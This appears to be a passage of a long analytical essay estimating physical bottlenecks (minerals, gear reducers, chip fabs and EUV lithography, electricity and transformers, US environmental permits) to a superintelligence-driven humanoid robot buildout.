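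New mines are among the slowest industrial projects, commonly taking 15 years or more from the discovery of a deposit to first production. Exploration, finance and permits account for much of that time, and a superintelligence with government backing could shorten all three. It would still have to dig the mine and build the processing plant, which usually takes several years. Some lithium producers also wait a year or more for the sun to evaporate most of the salty water in their open ponds. Other extraction methods avoid the ponds but need more equipment.

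Binder finds that costlier mining and energy slow long-run growth only modestly. But if new mines don't open until the fourth year, extra material for robots built in the first year would have to come from existing mines, idle mines that can reopen, stockpiles and scrap.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

A chip shortage caused carmakers to build millions fewer vehicles in 2021 than they had planned. When sales collapsed in spring 2020, they had cancelled their chip orders, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Demand for cars recovered sooner than the carmakers expected, and by then they had to wait behind those other customers. Many of the chips they lacked were old, simple designs that cost a few dollars or less, but a $30,000 car couldn't leave the factory without them.

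This is strong evidence against judging a part's importance by its share of total cost, as Binder's reply about chips partly did. The shortage lasted well into 2022, even though carmakers were willing to pay far more than usual, because chipmakers couldn't quickly add capacity for old designs.

Still, the industry kept producing and lost perhaps a tenth of its planned output. Carmakers saved chips for their most profitable models, sold some cars without features such as heated seats, and parked unfinished cars until the missing parts arrived. Tesla rewrote its software to work with chips that were easier to get, and its deliveries rose 87% in 2021, which would not have been possible if its cars had needed a fixed set of chips.

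The shortage began with a bad forecast. An AI planner would probably not have cancelled the orders, so it might have avoided most of the damage. A robot buildout would be harder because it would need many times more parts than anyone had ever made, and a perfect forecast wouldn't supply them.

### Getting round a shortage

The most promising way to ease the reducer shortage is to change how reducers are made. Schaeffler, a German supplier to carmakers, thinks machining strain wave gears could become a major bottleneck for humanoids, so it presses the metal into shape instead. Pressing takes seconds per step instead of minutes and cuts the material needed by more than 75%, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026).

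Designers can also simplify the robot. Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, has filed patents on a design that uses only seven basic types of actuator for all 42 and leaves out one joint in the trunk, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. The joints themselves could be simplified too. 张 (2026), in *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, quotes a Schaeffler manager's complaint that workers still need dozens of bolts to assemble a single joint.

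Simple redesigns don't always help as much as they seem to. If a company replaced a humanoid's legs with wheels and no longer needed planetary reducers, output would still stop at 500,000 robots, because each would need four cycloidal reducers. If the company also replaced those with strain wave gears, each robot would need 16, and the world's supply would be enough for 750,000 robots. Removing both of the scarcest parts would therefore raise the limit by only half.

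If prices rose, robot makers could outbid most other buyers. If each of the ten planetary and cycloidal reducers in a humanoid normally costs $300, a tenfold price rise would add $27,000 to the cost of the robot. If the robot did $240,000 worth of work a year, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, it would earn that back in about six weeks.

Taking parts from other users can backfire, though. Robotic arms also need precision reducers, and factories need those arms to make cars, electronics and more robots. The machine tools that grind gears contain ball screws, so if humanoid makers took the whole supply of ball screws, as the 2.5 million limit assumes, nobody could build new machines to make more reducers.

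People who expect a fast buildout also have a more general reply. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and growth, points out that the better an intelligence is at getting round one bottleneck, the better it will probably be at getting round the next. A superintelligence that can redesign a gear can probably redesign a torque sensor too, so a long list of possible shortages is less worrying than it looks.

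The argument is stronger for finding solutions than for putting them into production. Schaeffler has supplied more than two million pressed strain wave gears over ten years, mostly drawing on its experience with cars. It has finished testing a version for humanoids but won't start making it at scale until 2027. Its past average of about 200,000 gears a year would supply only 17,000 humanoids, so even this proven method would need hundreds of times more capacity to supply 12 million.

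## Chip factories as a limit on robots and computing

Several people who have thought about an industrial explosion expect chips to hold it back more than any other product. A gear maker can expand by buying more grinding machines, but a maker of advanced chips needs a new factory, called a fab, which costs $10–25 billion and usually takes two to four years to build. Whether chips would hold back robots depends on the kind of chip. The chips that control a robot's joints are cheap and simple, but the ones that run its AI come from a few highly specialised fabs.

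### From an empty site to finished chips

Chips begin as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits in layers. To build a fab, a company first needs a site with plenty of power and water, a design and permits. Builders then put up the shell and install the wiring and plumbing. Lifts and air-handling equipment follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, and the company brings in the production machines, or tools, only when the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. The cleanroom's air must be almost free of dust, because a single speck can ruin a chip.

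A large fab can hold 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, according to Semiconductor Digest. That makes about 100,000 connections in total. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, but the most advanced ones can take months. Engineers then have to qualify each tool, which means showing that it gives the same result every time.

The next problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula for it is

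yield = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a new production line has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A small control chip of 0.1 square centimetres would have a yield of 95%, but an AI processor with 8 square centimetres of silicon would have a yield of only 2%. If engineers reduced the defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the processor's yield would rise to 45%. Chipmakers do better than this in practice, because they can switch off the faulty parts of a large processor and sell the rest. But a new fab can still make simple chips well long before it can make AI processors well.

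Improving yield is slow because an advanced wafer goes through thousands of steps, which take about three months. A small change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Engineers can start new batches every day and inspect half-finished wafers, but they still wait months to see the full effect of a change. Fabs using the newest processes have typically needed one to two years to reach good yields.

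Because of this delay, new advanced fabs could contribute almost nothing to the first million robots a month in AI 2027. The scenario's special economic zones appear around the middle of 2028. An advanced chip in a robot built that December would have to start as a blank wafer by about September, in a fab that was already working.

### How long fabs take to build

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The table shows the average time from the start of construction to production, with figures from the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

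| Location | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 22 |
| World average | 682 | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| United States | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The differences are small. China, where Tesla's car plant reached trial production in about nine months, was slightly slower than average at building fabs. These averages cover three decades, so they may understate how fast China builds fabs now, but they give no reason to think its speed with car plants carries over to fabs.

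VerWey's figures leave out design and permits. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, includes both and finds a much larger gap. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives 19 months for Taiwan, and Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's figures for Europe and the United States as 34 and 38 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the slow American pace to permits and to builders not working around the clock. A special economic zone could fix both, which might bring the American time close to Taiwan's. A fivefold speed-up would then cut 19 months to less than four, but only if suppliers could deliver 2,000 tools that quickly.

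### TSMC's plants in Arizona

The best-documented recent case is in Arizona, where the Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, is building a group of fabs.

| Fab | Building | Tools | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | finished in 2022 | from December 2022 | high volume from late 2024 |
| Second | finished in April 2025 | planned for July–September 2026 | planned for the second half of 2027 |
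| Third | begun in April 2025 | | |
| Fourth | TSMC was seeking a permit in January 2026 | | |

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. The fab reached high-volume production more than four years later, two years after the first tools arrived. By then its yield was comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the Arizona Technology Council. But TrendForce reported that the first chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

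In 2022 TSMC planned to start production at the second fab by 2026, according to Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. It later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Even on the new schedule, production will start more than two years after the building was finished, and it had no production tools for over a year of that time.

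So some of that wait was a business decision, which a government in a hurry could have overruled. It is harder to argue that the two years from first tools to high-volume production at the first fab could have been shortened, although TSMC was also training a new workforce in a country where it had never run a fab this advanced.

### The machines that print advanced chips

The hardest tool to get is the lithography machine, which uses light to print each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Each weighs about 180 tons and costs around $300 million.

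An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest models, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Glass and almost every other material absorb this light, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers.

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines and then 110, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. In April, the company had expected only 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, SemiWiki reported. By October, it said that even the higher targets wouldn't satisfy its customers, some of whom wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030 (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026).

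At 30% a year, ASML's output would double in about two years and eight months. Its machines are also getting faster, from 230 wafers an hour for current models to 260 for one that ASML will introduce in 2027. If all 110 machines built in 2028 were the faster model, together they could process nearly twice as many wafers as the 65 built in 2026. ASML can also upgrade machines already in fabs, which is the quickest way to add capacity because it doesn't require building new machines.

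ASML is limited less by money than by the German company Zeiss, its only supplier of mirrors and other critical optics. ASML's quarterly profit has more than doubled in a year, to €5 billion (Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), but Zeiss can build the optical systems at just two sites in the world. In July 2026, Zeiss staff began moving into the first completed building of an expansion whose construction began four years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. The mirrors take months to make, and production isn't easy to expand, though Zeiss says it can grow further if necessary (van Gerven (2026), in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*).

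ASML is cutting the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If parts arrived fast enough, the same assembly space could produce 38–47% more machines a year. Human managers found that saving, so a superintelligence could presumably find others. Zeiss could polish many more mirrors at once, even if each one still took months, but it would first need more polishing and measuring equipment, which is highly specialised.

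The industry also grows more slowly because chipmakers, after several cycles of boom and bust, are reluctant to build fabs that might later stand idle. Elon Musk complained that the rate at which they are comfortable expanding is "much less than we would like" and announced his own fab project, Terafab (van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). A government could remove the financial risk, as it could for gear makers, but this would send even more orders to ASML.

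Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, relies on fabs that use older lithography and have to print the finest layers in several passes. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects. China is well placed to make robot bodies, but much less so to make the advanced chips that might control them.

### Which delays AI could remove

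An engineer who builds AI systems for an American fab estimates that if AI could do every kind of office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 17–18% a year instead of 14%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

| Constraint | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | design, scheduling and deliveries, saving 3–6 months out of 18–38 | concrete, steelwork and installation, in the right order |
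| EUV machines | engineering and planning | suppliers' expansion, 4–5 months of assembly, and testing |
| Yield | finding the causes of defects and choosing the next experiment | running real wafers, at months per batch |
| Chemical and reliability limits | planning other work around the waits | about a month for concrete to reach full strength, and weeks or months of equipment tests |
| Technicians | training, which could largely end the shortage | repairs that people have to do by hand |

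The engineer thinks even capable humanoid robots would add little to advanced fabs, which already move and process wafers automatically. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine could also do enormous damage. These are good reasons not to expect robots to make existing fabs much more productive, but they apply less to construction sites and ASML's suppliers, where more labor could help.

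The list of delays is more convincing than the growth rate. The engineer calls the 20–30% improvement a guess based on experience, and it doesn't follow from the individual constraints. As with robot factories, a 15-month wait determines when the first machines arrive, but not how many. The assumed AI is also weaker than a superintelligence, which might simulate the process well enough to need fewer test wafers, or invent another way of printing chips. These inventions would still need factories of their own, so they are unlikely to help much in the first year.

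The engineer says it would be convincing evidence of a faster expansion if, for example, ASML went from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML already plans to reach 110 in that time without superintelligence, but going from 110 to 200 would require Zeiss to expand far faster than it ever has.

### How many chips would ten million robots need?

Fabs use older processes, which don't need EUV machines, to make huge numbers of the chips that run motors and read sensors. If a humanoid needed as many of these chips as a car does, ten million humanoids would need only about a ninth as many as the car industry uses, and any car plants that switched to making robots would free up some supply. A shortage of simple chips could still hold up production, as it did for carmakers in 2021, but precision gears would probably run out first.

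Demand for the advanced chips that run the AI is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much computing a capable robot needs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a figure from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated in 2020 that one petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations a second, would plausibly be enough to match the human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range is from a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times as much.

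The server in Binder's estimate has eight processors and delivers about 30 petaflops per second. If each robot runs 24 hours a day and needs one petaflop per second, ten million robots would need 333,000 servers, or 2.7 million processors. At Binder's figure of $425,000 per server, the servers would cost $142 billion. That is about $14,000 per robot, roughly half of what Binder assumes the robot's body costs.

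The last column of the table converts these numbers into EUV machines. The conversion is based on 20 good processors per wafer and 20 EUV exposures per wafer, plus another 20 for memory and supporting chips. Each machine exposes 230 wafers an hour for half the hours in a year, or about a million exposures a year. These are round numbers, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

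| Petaflops per second per robot | Processors for 10 million robots | Cost of data centres | EUV machines needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27,000 | $1.4 billion | less than one |
| 1 | 2.7 million | $142 billion | 5 |
| 10 | 27 million | $1.4 trillion | 53 |
| 100 | 267 million | $14 trillion | 530 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, advanced chips would not prevent the buildout in AI 2027. The five EUV machines needed are less than a tenth of what ASML makes in a year, and hundreds are already running in fabs. The calculation assumes that the processors always run at full speed. If the software used only a third of their capacity, the robots would need about eight million processors and 16 EUV machines, which is still manageable. If each robot needed ten petaflops or more, chips would become a serious obstacle, since the robots would need over 80% of a year's new EUV machines.

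The last row applies to a billion robots even on the central estimate, because a hundred times as many robots would need a hundred times as much computing. Making enough processors for them within a year would take 530 EUV machines, which is nearly five years of production at the rate ASML plans for 2028. The limited supply of chips is therefore a much stronger objection to Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots a year than to the million a month in AI 2027.

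### Using existing chips and smaller models

The first robots wouldn't have to wait for new processors. Nvidia, the leading supplier, already sells several million AI processors a year, and a company with superintelligence would own or rent a great many. It could use some of them to plan the robots' work. A humanoid also needs an on-board computer, because a distant data centre would respond too slowly when the robot starts to fall, but that computer could be much less powerful than the one that plans its work.

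Processors moved to robots would have to stop doing other work. Binder calculates that the computing that runs one robot could instead do the work of about four office employees, without the expense of a body. Private companies might prefer to use their processors for office work while it remains valuable. A government planning a military buildout, or an AI put in charge of the zones' economy, could choose robots instead.

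Better software could further reduce the need for chips. Most factory work is repetitive, so a small model could handle it and consult a large one only when something unexpected happened. If the large model was needed a tenth of the time and the small one used very little computing, the robots would need only about a tenth as many processors in data centres. Binder expects AI built for particular tasks to need less computing than the brain. A superintelligence should be especially good at writing better software, and a more efficient model, unlike a new gear design, could be in use on every robot within days.

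### The disagreement under Binder's post

The commenter who raised the subject with Binder thought that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital. Doubling chip production every year with current technology could be tricky. But the commenter thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, so he or she disagreed with Binder less than it might seem.

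Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital. He was describing an economy already organised for fast growth, not one starting from today's factories. The commenter doubted that spending alone could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader said that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that making more chips on older processes might be quite feasible.

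Binder's figures support his point about cost. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and chips are about half of the capital in them. But an input with a small cost can still limit production. ASML's 65 machines cost only about $20 billion a year, and no fab can print the most advanced chips without them. Binder also accepts that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, the cost could slow growth a lot, though he doesn't expect that to last long.

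He said the chip industry, which he hasn't studied in detail, should be easy to add to his model. The most useful version would treat EUV machines and their optics as separate industries with their own lead times, instead of averaging them with other machinery and electronics. That would show whether chips limit the first doubling or only later ones.

Real robots will provide better evidence on how much computing is necessary. If a humanoid can do a full day of varied factory work with one petaflop per second or less, existing chips should be enough for the first ten million. If it needs ten petaflops per second or more, the commenter's worry about chip supply applies much earlier. ASML's deliveries in 2027 and 2028 will show whether Zeiss can expand faster when customers will pay almost any price. TSMC's second Arizona fab will show whether an experienced team can go from installing the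 first tools to good yields in much less than the two years it took at the first fab.

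## Electricity supply and grid equipment

If factories made a million robots a month, the robots, the factories and the data centres running the robots' AI would together need a small share of the electricity a large country already generates. Getting power to a new site is harder, because customers now wait years for large transformers and gas turbines.

### Power for robots, factories and AI

Binder's figure of one kilowatt per robot is what a humanoid would draw if it used up a two-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours. At that rate, 12 million robots running continuously would draw 12 gigawatts (GW), or 2.4% of the roughly 500 GW that American power stations generate on average.

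Data centres are a closer comparison, since they are also a new and fast-growing use of electricity. They consumed about 415 billion kilowatt-hours worldwide in 2024, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) announcement *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption rose 17% the following year. They therefore used an average of about 55 GW in 2025, more than four times what the robots would need. The IEA expects their consumption to double by 2030.

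The energy needed to make a humanoid robot can be roughly estimated from figures for metals and cars. Suppose each robot contains 40 kilograms of new aluminium, at 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and 25 kilograms of steel, at 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Making the battery might take another 100 kilowatt-hours. If machining and assembly used 3,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a carmaker needs for a whole car, the total would be 3,850 kilowatt-hours per robot. Making a million robots a month would then take about 5 GW. This estimate leaves out chips and mining, but it probably overstates the energy used in assembly, and it counts the coal used in steelmaking as electricity.

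The new factories would add to this. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs 590,000 tons. If 20 assembly plants each weighed that much and were made entirely of steel, producing the steel within a year would take about 8 GW. The real figure would be far lower because factories are mostly concrete, which takes much less energy per ton to make. Parts factories and mines would also need materials.

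The AI's share of electricity use is the least certain. One of Binder's servers could control about 30 robots if each robot needed one petaflop per second. If the server and its cooling used 15 kilowatts, the AI would add half a kilowatt per robot, or 6 gigawatts for 12 million robots. At ten petaflops per second per robot, the AI would need 60 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

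On the central assumptions, running 12 million robots and their AI while making another 12 million robots a year would take about 23 GW. If output doubled every two months, only about 3.4 million robots would exist in December 2028. Those robots and their AI would use 5 GW and the factories making robots another 5 GW, for a total of about 10 GW, or 2% of average American generation.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

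Power from a large plant passes through a step-up transformer, which raises its voltage for long-distance lines, and then through others that lower it again near the customer. Switchgear connects circuits and disconnects them when a fault occurs. A new factory site needs transformers and switchgear even where there is plenty of spare generating capacity.

The table's recent average US waits for transformers and switchgear come from *Mind the gap*, by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Energize's *Global grid expansion faces delays as supply chain pressures mount* reports the recent wait for cables, from an IEA survey. The recent waits for turbines come from Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

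| Equipment | Wait | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks | mid-2025 |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | 143 weeks | mid-2025 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | mid-2025 |
| Cables for transmission lines | 2–3 years | early 2025 |
| Gas turbines from Siemens Energy | about 3 years | August 2026 |
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova | delivery in 2031 | August 2026 |

Waits for transformers don't seem to have shortened much since. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, March 2026) put them well above 24 months in most major markets, and at 36 to 48 months for some specialised units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives somewhat shorter waits of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. In October, GE Vernova had $42.2 billion of unfilled orders for grid equipment, 60% more than a year earlier (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats,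 Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). At the division's current sales of $3.9 billion a quarter, that is almost three years of work.

Demand for transformers rose faster than factories could expand. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports that American demand grew 274% for step-up transformers and 116% for other large power transformers from 2019 to 2025. Each new solar or wind farm needs its own step-up transformer. Power Magazine reports an estimated 30% shortfall in power transformers for 2025 and a 77% rise in their price since 2019.

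Large transformers are also slow to make. Manufacturers design most of them for a particular site, and skilled workers wind the copper coils partly by hand. The finished core and coils dry in an oven for days before a high-voltage test, and if the transformer fails, workers may have to take it apart. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let the magnetic field pass through with little loss. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produces this steel, according to *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026), and the United States imports roughly 80% of its large power transformers.

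The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades nearest the flame. They spin in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and air flowing through tiny channels inside them keeps them from melting. Foundries cast the most demanding blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, and the few foundries that can do this also supply jet engine makers.

A new site may also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Before connecting a large plant or factory, the grid operator's engineers simulate whether the existing lines could cope if one of them failed. If they couldn't, someone has to pay for upgrades. When a project drops out of the queue, the engineers often have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. New American power plants have commonly taken around five years from first requesting a connection to operating. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) reports record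 queues worldwide, and IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* says more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting, although developers will never build many of them.

### Jumping the queue

Much of the wait for a transformer or turbine is spent in line behind other customers. Fayyaz writes that large transformers usually took 7 to 14 months before the pandemic, with much the same manufacturing process. A government that gave robot zones priority could therefore hope for delivery in about a year without any improvement in manufacturing, though other buyers would wait longer, as car buyers did in 1942.

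The required transformer capacity is also manageable. If electricity passes through four transformers on its way to a factory, supplying 10 GW takes roughly 40 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer capacity. Rystad Energy expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 GVA of annual production capacity in 2026. The new transformer plants will need time to reach full output, and expanding further could be slow because the machines that make transformers take two to four years to procure, according to Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer*.

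Turbines are similar. GE Vernova (2026), the American manufacturer, told investors in July that it had reached a production rate of 20 GW a year, although it had shipped only 3 GW in the previous quarter. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year. At those rates, the two companies would together produce 10 GW in less than four months. About 80% of the turbine capacity GE Vernova has under contract is for traditional customers such as utilities, so a government could meet the zones' needs by delaying some of those orders. Builders would still have to put up the rest of each power station.

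Raising total output is slower. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028 and 30 GW by 2030, a pace that would double output in about seven years. The pace is slow partly because manufacturers are cautious. An analyst quoted by Jaffe says the 2030 expansion depends on firm orders, and Mitsubishi's finance chief says that doubling its capacity doesn't mean immediately seeking twice the orders. But GE Vernova can reach 30 GW by adding machinery to its existing factories, and customers' deposits are paying for it. A government willing to guarantee orders could probably get some of that increase sooner, if the blade foundries could keep up.

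Switchgear production seems easier to expand. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one common type in 2025 and plans to ship about 10,500 this year, 17% more, by adding shifts and automating more of the work. An AI managing a factory could quickly extend both measures.

### Ways of getting power sooner

The simplest way to avoid a grid queue is to generate power on site. In October 2025, VoltaGrid, a Texas company, agreed to supply Oracle's data centres with 2.3 GW from banks of gas engines. These engines are like very large truck engines and don't need turbine blades. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, which led to a dispute over permits. Smaller turbines based on jet engines are another option, but GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the second quarter and shipped only 16.

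Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is being built, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The power used by AI data centres swings quickly, and gas plants cannot easily adjust their output to match, so the IEA expects batteries to become critical for these sites. Robots should be easier to supply, because thousands of them charging at different times would add up to a fairly steady load. Their batteries would also help, since twelve million robots with two kilowatt-hours each could store enough energy to work for two hours without the grid.

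Solar panels need neither turbines nor fuel. In 2025 Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, used solar panels and old car batteries to power a small data centre in Nevada. Supplying 23 GW around the clock would take about 92 GW of panels in a sunny place where they average a quarter of their maximum output. Chinese developers installed that much in May 2025 alone, as they hurried to beat a change in pricing rules. Storing 16 hours of supply would take about 370 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, nearly a fifth of the world's annual production. The system would still need backup generators for long cloudy spells.

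Using the existing grid better could be quicker still. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so there is spare capacity most of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at times when the grid was strained. That is more than three times the 23 GW. A factory that stops for a few hours at such times loses very little output. The estimate depends on the new users being in the right places and on local lines being able to carry the power.

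A government could also pay existing electricity users to shut down. During the West Coast power crisis of 2000–2001, a federal agency paid aluminium smelters in the Pacific Northwest to stay shut and used their power elsewhere. Robot makers need aluminium, so bitcoin mines would be a better choice today. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6–2.3% of American electricity in 2023, or about 3 to 11 GW. At 11 GW, shutting down the mines would cover the whole demand in December 2028, though some miners have since converted their sites to AI.

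Restarting an old power station is usually slower. Constellation, an American power company, announced in 2024 that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island to sell its electricity to Microsoft. It first aimed for 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. Although the reactor closed only in 2019, bringing back its 0.8 GW would take about three years. Keeping an ageing plant open is much easier. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the US government ordered it to keep running.

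### China's larger building programme

China added roughly 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025. The United States plans to add a record 86 GW in 2026, according to Energy Storage Wire. Both figures overstate how much extra electricity the additions will supply. More than half of China's additions were solar panels, which produce nothing at night, and more than a quarter of the American total is batteries, which only store power. With typical running hours, the Chinese additions might supply an average of 100 GW and the American ones 18 GW.

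The American figure is close to the 23 GW that 12 million robots, their factories and their AI would need, but data centre operators and other users already plan to use that supply. China could provide 23 GW from about three months of additions. It also has many coal plants that run only about half the time, so in an emergency it could burn more coal while it built cleaner sources.

American zones would therefore depend more on taking power from existing users. Factories drawing a total of ten gigawatts could use existing grid connections if they were spread across converted car plants, closed smelters and retired power stations. A single new zone in the desert drawing the same amount, about as much as New York City uses on a hot summer afternoon, would need all new lines and transformers.

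### After the first million a month

The next table extends *AI 2027*'s scenario by doubling monthly robot output every year after 2028. It assumes that no robots wear out, that each robot needs one kilowatt plus half a kilowatt for its AI, and that the energy needed to make a robot stays the same.

| December | Robots made per month | Robots in existence | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 million | 3.4 million | 10 GW |
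| 2029 | 2 million | 21 million | 42 GW |
| 2030 | 4 million | 55 million | 104 GW |
| 2031 | 8 million | 125 million | 229 GW |

A shortage of electricity is unlikely to prevent the outcome in the first row. Several of the measures above could provide ten gigawatts, and none of them requires a new invention. Electricity could be a constraint if each robot needed ten petaflops per second or more. Even the 3.4 million robots of December 2028 would then need 17 GW for their AI instead of 1.7 GW, on top of whatever the AI companies were using for other work.

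The increase during 2029 is 31 GW, more than the United States now adds per year but about a third of what China adds. By 2031 the yearly increase is 125 GW, more than China adds now. The table counts only robots. The mines, steelworks and machine-tool factories of an economy that doubles every year would need much more electricity, which is why Binder finds that electricity takes four to five years to double the first time.

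By then some of the robots could be building power stations. Solar farms suit them because the work consists of repeating a few simple steps on open ground. Panel factories can also expand without turbine foundries. But panels and batteries require a lot of capital per unit of electricity. In AI Frontiers, Binder estimates that an automated economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double in size at today's production costs.

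## Permits, environmental review and special economic zones

The United States built its war plants of the 1940s before it had its main environmental laws. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in January 1970 and the modern Clean Air Act at the end of that year. The speed of wartime construction therefore can't reflect time spent getting permits under these laws, although Kokotajlo argues that the speed of past mobilisations already reflects the time people spent overcoming red tape. In AI 2027, governments avoid permit delays by waiving the rules in special economic zones. Whether the US government could do that within months depends on which approvals a plant needs and who has the power to waive them.

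### What a factory needs permission for

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions. A company's construction project needs a NEPA review only if the company needs something from a federal agency, such as a grant, a lease of federal land or a permit to fill in wetlands. An air permit doesn't trigger a review, because Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act.

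The depth of the review depends on the likely harm. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) restates that NEPA requires a detailed statement only for "major Federal actions significantly affecting" the environment. The review times in the table come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

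| Approval | When a factory needs it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | A federal decision about the plant would significantly affect the environment | 2.2 years (median for 2024) |
| Environmental assessment | A federal decision would have smaller or uncertain effects | 9.6 months (average for transport projects) |
| Categorical exclusion | The agency has already found that decisions of this kind do little harm | days to months |
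| Air permit for a major source | The plant could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry | up to a year by law, once the application is complete |
| Wetlands permit | The builder wants to fill in wetlands or streams | several months or more |
| Zoning and building permits | almost always | weeks to more than a year |

A large plant also needs the grid operator's approval to connect, and may then have to wait for its transformers.

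A robot assembly plant could probably avoid the slowest approvals. Much of a car plant's air pollution comes from the paint shop, and humanoid robots need little painting. Steelworks, foundries and gas power stations pollute far more than robot assembly and would usually need a major-source permit. A converted car plant already has its zoning, water permits and grid connection, although the new owner might have to amend them.

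### How long reviews take

The median environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Federal agencies finished 1,903 statements from 2010 to 2024. Only 118, or 6%, took a year or less, and 15 took 13 to 14 years. The Council on Environmental Quality counts from an agency's formal announcement of the review to the final statement. This leaves out any earlier studies and the agency's decision, which typically comes almost three months after the final statement.

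In AI 2027, special economic zones go from creation to producing a million robots a month in about half a year. An ordinary environmental impact statement would take more than four times as long.

Few factories need a full environmental impact statement, however. About 99% of NEPA reviews take one of the shorter forms. Full statements average about 127 a year nationwide, and many of those are for highways, forest plans and other public projects. No official count shows how many were for factories, but the number must be small.

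The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposes weakening environmental review law, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. That is plausible for the average project, but the average includes many routine decisions, and a zone with dozens of factories would be far from routine.

Opponents have challenged about 16% of impact statements in court and less than 1% of all NEPA decisions, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Large, controversial projects attract more lawsuits, so a robot zone's chance of ending up in court would probably be well above 16%. A lawsuit doesn't stop construction unless a judge orders it, though lenders may hold back money until the case is over.

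### What changed in 2025 and 2026

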